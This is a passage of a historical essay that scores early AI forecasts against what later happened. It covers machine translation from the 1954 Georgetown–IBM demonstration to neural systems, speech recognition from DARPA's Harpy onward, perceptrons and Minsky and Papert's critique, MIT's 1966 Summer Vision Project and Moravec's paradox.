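In January 1954, a computer that translated Russian made the front pages of American newspapers. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, thinks this was the first non-numerical use of a computer that most people had heard of. At IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed an English translation every six or seven seconds. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials, planned the experiment with IBM. The linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

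IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) records Dostert's forecast that "five, perhaps three years hence", machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. He had technical subjects in mind, each with its own dictionary, and estimated that scientific and technical literature might need as many as a hundred rules.

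The demonstration used six grammar rules. Its dictionary had 250 entries, counting stems and endings separately, with at most two English equivalents for each. Garvin included only what the chosen sentences needed. Most of these sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal", and about a dozen covered more general subjects. None had questions, negatives or subordinate clauses.

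Each entry carried code numbers that told the program which rule to apply and what to look for in the neighbouring entries:

1. Swap two words if the first carries a certain code.
2. Choose between two translations by a code on the next item.
3. Choose by a code on the previous item, and if the code is missing, move the translation in front of that item.
4. Choose by a code on the previous item and keep the order.
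5. Choose by a different code on the next item, for example to decide whether to add "the".
6. Copy the first translation.

The journalists' favourite sentence, *Velichina ugla opredelyaetsya otnosheniem dliny dugi k radiusu*, shows most of them at work:

1. Rule 6 copies "magnitude" for *velichina*.
2. The program splits *ugla* into *ugl-*, which can mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. Rule 2 finds the code for the second translation on the ending and chooses "angle".
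3. Rule 3 translates the ending as "of" and moves it forward, which gives "of angle".
4. Rule 6 copies "is determined" for *opredelyaetsya*.
5. Rule 5 chooses "the relation" over "relation" for the stem of *otnosheniem*, and rule 3 puts "by" in front of it.
6. *Dliny* and *dugi* become "of length" and "of arc", in the same way as "of angle".
7. *K* can mean "to" or "for". Rule 2 finds the code for "to" on the stem of *radiusu*, and rule 3 drops the ending, because *k* has already supplied the preposition.

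The result was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The choice of "angle" was sound, because the Russian ending *-a* does distinguish "angle" from "coal". Other codes worked only for the chosen sentences. The verb *yavlyaetsya* came out as "appears" after "Vladimir" and as "constitutes" after "law", because Garvin had coded those two nouns differently. Given a Russian sentence meaning that Vladimir was an important factor, the computer would have printed "Vladimir appears an important factor". Hutchins concludes that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that Garvin had tailored the rest to the occasion.

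The demonstration brought Georgetown about $400,000 over three years from the Central Intelligence Agency, through the National Science Foundation, and nearly $1.5 million later. Georgetown's enlarged group examined the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them, although Dostert had based his forecast on that method.

Forecasts of a machine that could read printed Russian also slipped. Dostert expected one in "possibly three to five years", according to Ubell (1954) in the New York Herald Tribune. In August 1957 Erwin Reifler, who led the translation group in Seattle, expected one in about two years, and in 1959 the best estimates were again five years. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that read ordinary printed type. That was 22 years after Dostert's forecast, a lateness ratio of 4.4 even on his longer estimate of five years.

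### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected those later estimates, was a logician whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had appointed in 1951 as the first researcher on machine translation. The field had the equivalent of about three full-time workers in 1952 and between 200 and 250 by the end of 1958, when it was spending about $3 million a year. Bar-Hillel visited most of the American groups that autumn and became convinced that many were pursuing an impossible goal.

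In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel said he had almost a full demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He used the term for translation as good as an average qualified human's, with nobody correcting the output.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based the argument on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and any reader knows at once which one is meant. Bar-Hillel said that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer do the same.

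Grammar doesn't settle the meaning of "pen" the way the Russian ending settled "angle". The word "in" doesn't settle it either, since an inkstand can be in a playpen and a writing pen can be in an inkstand. Readers can tell which pen is meant because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which a dictionary doesn't tell them. When Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

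He also explained why the field felt closer to success than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 translations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) remain. But those four words are the hard ones, so the work is further from done than the drop to 81 suggests.

The argument shows convincingly that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but it is a much weaker proof that machines can never have this knowledge. Bar-Hillel allowed that one could imagine a machine making the inference about the chairs. Nobody had yet proposed how to do this in general, but that didn't mean nobody ever would.

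He recommended that researchers pursue a more modest goal, a partnership in which the machine did part of the work and an editor finished it. He thought such a service could soon become commercial.

### What ALPAC measured

In 1964, the American agencies paying for the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to assess whether the work was worth funding. ALPAC (1966) examined how much the government paid for translations from Russian, how long they took and how well people could read them.

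The Air Force's machine translations, which editors corrected, cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The government's Joint Publications Research Service, which used part-time human translators, charged $16 per thousand English words. The machine system took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while the Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. Keyboard work was a very small part of the machine system's cost, so even a perfect print reader would have saved little.

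A 1965 study had tested people on the same Russian documents in human and machine translation. Compared with readers of the human version, they did worse on every measure:

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
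| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Russian for guinea pigs is literally "sea piglets". One system translated this as "the maritime piglets" and another as "sea SVINKI", leaving the second word in Russian. In the Air Force's version, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". The committee compared these translations with eleven sentences from the 1954 system and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that this comparison was unfair, because the 1954 system could translate only sentences of the kind its makers had prepared.

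The committee found no shortage of translators and "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding computational linguistics as a science and, separately, practical improvements such as better ways to judge translations, faster editing and production, and computer-made glossaries. In a German military trial, translators using ordinary reference works had taken 66 per cent longer on average than those with such a glossary.

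ALPAC put American spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer for machine translation research in the United States, because some of the total went on computer equipment, foreign groups and other kinds of linguistics. A well-known AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes states that the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects after the report. Hutchins describes a less sudden end, since Georgetown had received nothing after 1963, while the project at Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the one at the University of Texas until 1975. But he agrees that substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, and that people learned to keep quiet about an interest in machine translation. Josselson (1971), who ran the Wayne State project, by then blamed the failure on "the very nature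 of language itself".

The committee's figures were more favourable to machine translation than its conclusion was. By its own estimate, human translation was cheaper than unedited machine output only for documents with more than twenty readers. For a paper that three specialists wanted to skim, machine translation was cheaper, provided they could tolerate the quality of the writing.

### Pierce's letter and DARPA's target

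J. C. R. Licklider estimated in 1960 that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. Pierce turned to the subject in October 1969 with a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the leading American acoustics journal. He wrote, as quoted in IEEE slides from 2021: "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away. Special-purpose speech recognition is severely limited." According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, he compared the field's appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea" and going to the moon, where two men had walked three months earlier.

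Pierce's main argument resembled Bar-Hillel's. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises it with the example of a conversation on a noisy train. A native English speaker can follow it where a foreigner with fluent English can't, because listeners constantly guess at what they haven't heard properly. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would require the intelligence and language knowledge of a native speaker. His letter helped stop speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years.

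The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, however, thought a narrow enough task might make up for the missing intelligence, because a system could then rule out most sentences in advance as things its user was unlikely to ask. In 1971 the agency started the Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran for five years and cost about $15 million. Unusually for AI at the time, it had numerical goals. By 1976 a system was to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker. It was to handle 1,000 words in an artificial grammar and a restricted task, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. Processing could take a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer capable of 100 million instructions a second.

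Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, reviewed the final systems in 1977. The difficulty of each task depends on how many words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence, so that number needs to be reported with the score.

| System | Builder | Words | Possible next words, on average | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | | 1,000 | Not fixed | More than 90% |
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 33 | 95% |
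| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 33 | 91% |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 46 | 74% |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman | 1,097 | About 195 | 44% |
| SDC | System Development Corporation | 1,000 | 105 | 24% |

Harpy met the goals. It answered document requests from three men and two women, each of whom first read 20 to 30 sentences to tune it, and needed only about 28 million instructions per second of speech. Hearsay-II reached similar accuracy with the easier grammar, but it was tested on only 22 sentences from one speaker and was 2 to 20 times slower.

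### How Harpy searched

With 33 possible words at each point, there are about 1.3 billion possible sentences of six words. Harpy avoided this combinatorial explosion by merging everything that sentences had in common into a single network:

1. Before anyone spoke, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of every word and rules for how neighbouring words run together. The result was a network of about 15,000 states, each standing for a sound at some place in a sentence. Every path from start to finish spelled out a permitted sentence.
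2. When somebody spoke, Harpy cut the signal into short segments and compared each one with 98 stored patterns of speech sounds.
3. It extended all the paths it was following by one segment and added a penalty for each poor match.
4. It dropped every path whose total penalty was much worse than the best one, then went on to the next segment.
5. At the end it traced the best complete path back to the beginning and read off the words.

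Suppose that the penalties after two words are 10 for "tell me", 13 for "sell me" and 40 for "give me", and that Harpy drops any phrase whose penalty is more than 15 above the lowest. It drops "give me" but keeps "sell me", which can still win if the next sounds fit it better. This method, now called beam search, follows several possibilities at once and never has to go back. It can lose the right answer if a cough makes that answer score very badly for a moment.

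DARPA did not fund a second five-year programme, although the first had publicly met its target. The results suggest that this was because the target specified accuracy under favourable conditions, and meeting it had not produced anything that an officer or a librarian would want to use. Harpy could recognise only the sentences in its network, so someone who phrased a request differently would at best get the nearest permitted sentence. The systems with freer grammars understood fewer than half of the sentences they were given. Harpy was also within the speed limit only on the hypothetical computer specified in 1971. On the computer at Carnegie Mellon, which carried out about a third of a million instructions a second, a question that took three seconds to ask took about four minutes to process.

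### Learning from recordings and translations

Harpy's network came partly from Dragon, a system that James Baker had built at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon attached probabilities to its paths, and at IBM a group under Frederick Jelinek was developing the same idea. Instead of writing rules for what people say and how they say it, they estimated both from examples. A tutorial at ICASSP (2005), a conference on signal processing, gives the principle. For a recorded sound S, the program looks for the words W that make

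P(W) × P(S | W)

as large as possible. The first term is how likely anyone is to say those words, which the program estimates from large amounts of text. The second is how likely those words are to produce that sound, which it estimates from transcribed recordings. Suppose the sound fits "wreck a nice beach" one and a half times as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" a thousand times as often. The program chooses "recognise speech", by a factor of nearly 700. This is a crude form of the guessing that Pierce had described on the noisy train.

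In the late 1980s members of the IBM group applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. They estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Nobody had to enter the meanings of French words, because the program counted which English words appeared in the matching sentences. Bar-Hillel had thought his colleagues overestimated statistics, and had advised them never to let a machine choose a word just because it was the most frequent.

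DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s and had all the groups compete on the same recordings. The tests moved from text read aloud with a 1,000-word vocabulary to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (Price, 1998) reported that systems had improved remarkably over ten years but still performed significantly worse than people, and that their performance fell sharply with even a little noise. The year before, Baker's company had begun selling a program that took ordinary continuous dictation. Neural networks later replaced most of the separately estimated parts of these systems. In 2016 Microsoft's system got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, the same rate as professional transcribers. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings in many languages.

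Translation changed in the same way. Google switched its public service from statistical to neural translation in 2016. Neural translation networks process a whole sentence, and later ones process a whole passage, and they adjust how they represent each word based on the words around it.

### Who was right about translation

Dostert's forecast did not come true on time. In 1977 the Canadian government began using Météo, which translated weather bulletins from English into French with very little correction. If translating one subject between one pair of languages fulfills the forecast, the lateness ratio is 4.6 for his five-year estimate and 7.7 for his three-year estimate. But he had spoken of several languages and important fields. By that standard, 2016 is a better date, and the ratios are 12.4 and 20.7.

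ALPAC was right that machines would not soon translate general scientific text well enough to publish without an editor, but it was too pessimistic about how useful machine translation would be. Hutchins believes the system behind "sea SVINKI" was a forerunner of Systran, whose developer, Peter Toma, had founded the company that supplied the sample. The Air Force adopted Systran for Russian in 1970, the European Commission adopted it in 1976, and both found uses for rough translations. ALPAC had considered only American agencies' need for translation from Russian, not the need to translate between Canada's two official languages or to translate European trade documents. Victor Yngve of MIT made the best forecast in ALPAC's report. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon.

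Bar-Hillel was right that high-quality automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future, but wrong to rule it out "altogether". Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated the claim more strongly, saying that even for scientific texts automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified translators. Neural systems have approached that quality for languages with plenty of text. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese–English news translations were as good as human ones, though other researchers found that judges still preferred the human versions when they read whole documents. By 2025 the organisers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, were selecting difficult texts because the usual ones had become too easy.

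The problem of the pen is also solved, at least for sentences of that kind. Language models now interpret the pen in the sentence about Little John's box as a playpen. A set of puzzles named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd is a better test than one famous example. One puzzle is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Someone translating this into French has to know what "it" refers to, because the word for trophy is masculine and the word for suitcase is feminine. This again depends on knowing about sizes. By 2019 neural networks answered about 90 per cent of the original puzzles correctly.

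The networks did it with something like the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, though nobody compiled it. They learned a great deal about boxes, pens and suitcases by predicting words in enormous amounts of text. Bar-Hillel had also rejected the mathematician Warren Weaver's suggestion that enough words on either side would settle a word's meaning, because this works only for a reader who already knows about the world. He was right, but text turned out to be able to supply much of that knowledge too. He came close to seeing this when he wrote in the same survey that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce high-quality translations. This was a better forecast about method than any the optimists of the 1950s offered.

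One of his warnings still applies. He feared that readers would have no way of noticing occasional mistakes in smooth, grammatical output. The systems of 1966 made obvious errors such as "maritime piglets". Modern systems are wrong much less often, but their mistakes usually read fluently.

### Who was right about speech

Licklider predicted significant speech recognition by 1965. It took 3.2 times as long as he predicted if Harpy counts, and 7.4 times as long if the standard is a product that people could dictate to. Harpy met DARPA's target on time because the programme's planners had chosen conditions that existing methods could only just satisfy.

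Pierce was also right that general speech recognition was far away. A machine first matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations 47 years later, in 2016, and those recordings were still easier to transcribe than speech on a noisy train. He was only partly right about what recognition would require. Successful systems did need extensive knowledge of which words people are likely to say. But transcribing telephone conversations did not require a native speaker's intelligence, since the 2016 system could not have discussed the conversations it transcribed.

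In both fields, learning from examples replaced hand-written rules once there was enough recorded speech, translated text and computing power. Harpy's hand-written grammar was of little use for anything but requesting documents, but neural systems for both speech and translation later used its search method, beam search, to choose their words.

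## Perceptrons, computer vision and robots

Four years after the Georgetown demonstration, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, also predicted machines that would translate, read handwriting and obey spoken orders. He expected them to learn from examples. His machine, the perceptron, was the first neural network that many people heard of. By the end of the 1960s most AI researchers had dismissed the approach, and they didn't return to it for nearly twenty years.

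### How a perceptron learns

A grid of light sensors, the retina, receives a picture. Wires run at random from the sensors to association units, each of which switches on when enough of its sensors are active. A response unit then multiplies the signal from each association unit by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the answer is, for example, "square"; otherwise it is "circle". The Mark I, which the laboratory built with Navy money, had 400 sensors, 512 association units and eight response units.

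Training changes only the weights. Rosenblatt (1958), in an article for his laboratory's magazine, described a rule that strengthened the association units that were active while the experimenter forced the right answer. The rule that later became standard changes the weights only after a mistake. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) describes this rule as adding the inputs to the weights if the answer should have been "yes" and subtracting them if it should have been "no".

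Suppose three association units have weights of 2, −1 and −3, and the perceptron outputs "square" if the weights of the active units add up to more than zero, and "circle" otherwise. A square switches on the first and third units. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "circle". The rule adds 1 to the weights of the two active units, which become 3 and −2, and does not change the second because it was off. The same square now gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the perceptron correctly outputs "square".

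Correcting the perceptron's answer to one picture can make its answer to another wrong, so training goes through the pictures repeatedly. A 1962 theorem guarantees that the mistakes eventually stop, but only if some set of weights gets every picture right. If each picture is treated as a point whose coordinates are the signals from the association units, the perceptron makes at most (*R*/*γ*)² mistakes, where *R* is the distance from the origin to the farthest point and *γ* is the gap between the nearest point and a plane that divides the two classes. If *R* is 10 and *γ* is 1, it makes at most 100 mistakes, however many pictures there are. Halving the gap raises the limit to 400.

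### The press conference of July 1958

The Office of Naval Research announced its support for the project at a press event in Washington. The Mark I didn't exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704. The perceptron received pictures of squares placed at random on the left or right of a field. After thirty or forty squares it had learned to tell left from right, and it was right in 97 trials out of 100.

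Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reprints much of the press coverage of the perceptron. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second Times article, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", gave Rosenblatt's own, narrower forecasts. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* dates that article to 13 July. None of these predictions included a date, so they have no lateness ratios.

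| Who | Claim or forecast | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy, according to the Times | Machines that walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and are conscious | The first four came true; machines do not reproduce themselves, and nobody has established that any is conscious |
| Rosenblatt, according to the Times | Later perceptrons will recognise people and call out their names | Came true, with much larger networks |
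| Rosenblatt, in his article | Reading print and script, obeying speech and, one stage further on, translating speech; perhaps also summarising scientific papers | Came true, with much larger networks |
| Rosenblatt, on the more distant future | Automatic pilots, and a robot passenger that describes new environments in space | Partly true, mostly by other methods |
| The New Yorker | The perceptron is already capable of "what amounts to original thought" | False of the machine of 1958 |

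Rosenblatt's article does not include walking, reproduction or consciousness among the applications. He wrote that such speculation could not really be evaluated yet, that nobody should expect practical applications in the immediate future, and that the next stage might take two years or ten. He later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the Navy's funding of the project, told Olazaran that a government agency needs press releases to keep public support.

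Some of the exaggeration came from Rosenblatt himself, not from journalists. His article began by saying that a machine would soon exist that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and in 1959 he wrote that the perceptron could have original ideas. He exaggerated what the machine could already do, or would soon do, more than what it would do in the distant future.

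The demonstration happened to suit the machine. A simple perceptron treats two pictures as similar if they activate many of the same sensors, and two squares on the left usually do. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles if they had been about the same size and scattered over both sides. Rosenblatt admitted this weakness in print. In 1962 he listed fifteen unsolved problems and called two of them the "most baffling impediments": separating a figure from its background, and recognising relations such as one object being inside another.

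### What one unit cannot do

Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to find the perceptron's exact limits. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they restricted how much of the picture each association unit could receive as input, because a unit that received the whole picture could do the entire task by itself.

The simplest case is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit has weights *a* and *b* and answers "yes" when its total exceeds a threshold *t*:

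1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
2. With only the first input on, the answer must be "yes", so *a* is greater than *t*.
3. With only the second on, *b* must be greater than *t* for the same reason.
4. With both on, the total is *a* + *b*, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The unit answers "yes", which is wrong.

Training cannot solve this problem, because no suitable weights exist. Adding one unit between the inputs and the output does solve it. Olazaran gives a network in which this hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

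| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | No |

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the problem of determining whether an odd number of points are black. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from the entire retina. They also proved that no perceptron whose units each take input from a small area can determine whether a figure is in one piece.

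A figure made of three long parallel lines illustrates the second proof. A short bar at each end joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If the bars go to different lines, the figure is one continuous S, but if both go to the same line, it is in two pieces. Suppose both bars go to the top line and the total is 1 below the threshold, so that the perceptron correctly answers "not connected". Moving either bar alone to the bottom line connects the figure, so for the perceptron to answer correctly, each move must add more than 1 to the total. No unit takes input from both ends, so moving both bars adds more than 2, and the perceptron answers "connected" even though the figure is in two pieces again.

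H. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people are also bad at this. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. His reply was a good defence of the perceptron as a rough model of human vision, but it was less useful to anyone who wanted a practical machine, because an ordinary computer can answer both questions with a short program that checks the picture point by point.

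### The judgement on multilayer networks

Rosenblatt's supporters had an easier answer, which was to add layers. The engineer J. K. Hawkins had explained in a 1961 review that hidden units could compute exclusive-or. Training them was difficult because when a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, the error doesn't show which hidden unit caused it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on this in the early 1960s, and he told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

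Minsky and Papert wrote near the end of their book that they saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over to machines with many layers. They considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

This forecast has no date, and they phrased it as a hunch and invited others to test it. The hunch was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which several people had already worked out in some form. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The program measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight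 slightly to reduce the error.

For another twenty-five years people could argue that backpropagation worked only on fairly small problems. Then in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered an eight-layer network in the ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. The language models of 2026 also learn by backpropagation.

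Parts of the argument in *Perceptrons* have held up better than the hunch. Minsky and Papert thought that learning quickly requires "some significant prior structure", and the 2012 network had some. It applied the same small detectors all over the picture, so it didn't have to relearn a shape in every position, as the perceptron did with squares. Nobody found the theorem Minsky and Papert had looked for, a guarantee for multilayer networks as general as the one for the perceptron, although multilayer training succeeded in practice. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 proof that even for a network with two hidden threshold units, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

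### Whether the book ended the funding

Two groups working on neural networks had left the field about three years before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. These dates don't fit very well with the popular account, in which Rosenblatt oversold the perceptron, Minsky and Papert exposed it, and the money moved almost entirely to symbolic AI. Widrow's group turned to applications such as adaptive antennas in about 1965 because it could not train its multilayer networks. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Duda and Nilsson (1965), in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, were still asking the Air Force in March of that year to extend a contract for research on networks. The institute's main neural network project ran out of money in 1966, and its members went on to build Shakey, the robot in the Life article.

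Symbolic researchers had also been dismissive of neural networks for some time. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left them out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the standard collection of early AI papers, on the ground that progress was "barely discernible".

The book still did some damage. Its main arguments were circulating years before 1969. Minsky had published some of them in 1961, and he and Rosenblatt argued in public at conferences. Olazaran finds that the allocation of research money was one of the motives for writing the book. Papert later made fun of this in *One AI or Many?*, a fairy tale in which a jealous artificial sister wants "Lord DARPA's research funds" for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her natural sister. A satire written with hindsight is poor evidence of what motivated sponsors, but it confirms that the two sides saw themselves as rivals for money.

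*Perceptrons* probably did not start the decline, but it must have made the decline harder to reverse. After 1969, anyone who applied for a grant to study neural networks had to answer a respected book. Its proofs were correct, but it also included a hunch that readers easily mistook for another proof. Rosenblatt, who had the strongest reason to answer it, died in a boating accident in 1971.

### The Summer Vision Project

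Papert also wrote one of the most ridiculed plans in AI. The story is usually that MIT thought in 1966 that it could solve computer vision in a single summer, and in some versions it gave the job to one undergraduate. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) describes Papert's memo as a plan to solve most of the field's open problems that summer.

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo dated 7 July, proposed using the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert named eleven people and divided the work among them, with Gerald Sussman as coordinator. The system would first divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". It would then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name objects by matching them against a list of known ones.

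The goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders, with each face uniform in colour or texture, against a plain background. In August the group would move on to more complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The program would measure brightness through colour filters, join neighbouring points with similar surfaces into regions, then trace each region's outline and break it into segments. It might then recognise a cylinder by two neighbouring faces, one with a smooth convex outline and one bounded by two parallel straight lines and two curves.

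Papert called the stages goals and didn't promise that the system would see as people do, but the goals were very ambitious. The first phase had about three weeks, and researchers worked for decades on finding a cup against a cluttered background.

The group did write programs. Leslie Lamport, one of the eleven and later a celebrated computer scientist, lists a memo describing his, *Summer Vision Programs*, but says he has no memory of it and that it is of no technical interest. It is unclear how well the system handled the July scenes, but the larger task clearly outlasted the summer. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes further work on vision in detail, and *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) has a section headed "The Vision Project". By 1968 Adolfo Guzmán, another of the eleven, had written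 a program that separated overlapping blocks, but it worked from clean line drawings.

If the August stage counts as a plan, the group probably did not complete it. A lateness ratio is not useful here, because the horizon was under two months and dating success to 2012 would give a ratio of about 300.

### Moravec's paradox

The summer workers were trying to program something that sighted people do without effort. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to give computers adult-level performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Others later named this Moravec's paradox.

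Moravec's explanation, in the passage that Mitchell quotes, was that evolution has given the sensory and motor parts of the brain a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. People therefore misjudge which tasks are hard. Minsky put it more briefly: "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

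This was a fair description of 1988. Computers had beaten strong chess players, while mobile robots still had trouble crossing a room or, like the Pentagon's Autonomous Land Vehicle, staying on a road. Moravec's dates for human-level machines assumed that faster computers would close this gap. Many people have nevertheless treated his observation as a permanent rule about which jobs machines will do last, and that rule can be tested.

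It has failed for much of vision. By 2015 the best network's error rate on ImageNet was 3.6 per cent, below the 5.1 per cent of a person who had practised the task. Recognising faces, reading signs and describing photographs are now routine. Some simpler visual skills have lagged behind. On BabyVision, a test that includes following a line through a tangle and spotting small differences between shapes, the best model scored 49.7 per cent and adults scored 94.1 per cent, according to results reported in January 2026. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but any gap is odd in systems that can solve research problems in mathematics.

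Driverless cars arrived later than predicted. In 2015 a newspaper said that people would be "a permanent backseat driver" from 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk forecast more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within about a year. Mitchell, who recalls both predictions, wrote in mid-2021 that none of these predictions had come true. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities. It served only certain areas, so the 2015 prediction remained unfulfilled for most drivers, but driving in city traffic even in those areas takes a great deal of perception and quick reaction.

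Household robots fit Moravec's observation best. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that it had not seen in training, though slowly and with mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid called Neo, and planned to have an employee steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the same autumn that humanoids would not become dexterous by learning from videos, because human hands depend on a rich sense of touch that videos don't record. Housework has still proved harder for AI than the mathematical proofs of 2026, which is roughly the order of difficulty that Moravec described.

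Some critics doubt that Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or in tasks that are hopeless for both. They discuss the tasks where people and machines differ, and among those, tasks that are hard for one will tend to be easy for the other.

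Moravec's evolutionary account also has trouble explaining why networks matched a practised person at labelling photographs ten years before language models could pass for people in conversation. Language evolved far more recently than sight, so by his reasoning it should have been easier to automate. The supply of training examples explains the order of progress at least as well. The web holds billions of photographs and an enormous amount of text, and Waymo could record millions of miles of driving, but hardly anyone has recorded what a hand feels as it folds a shirt.

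## The critics Dreyfus and Lighthill, scored in their turn

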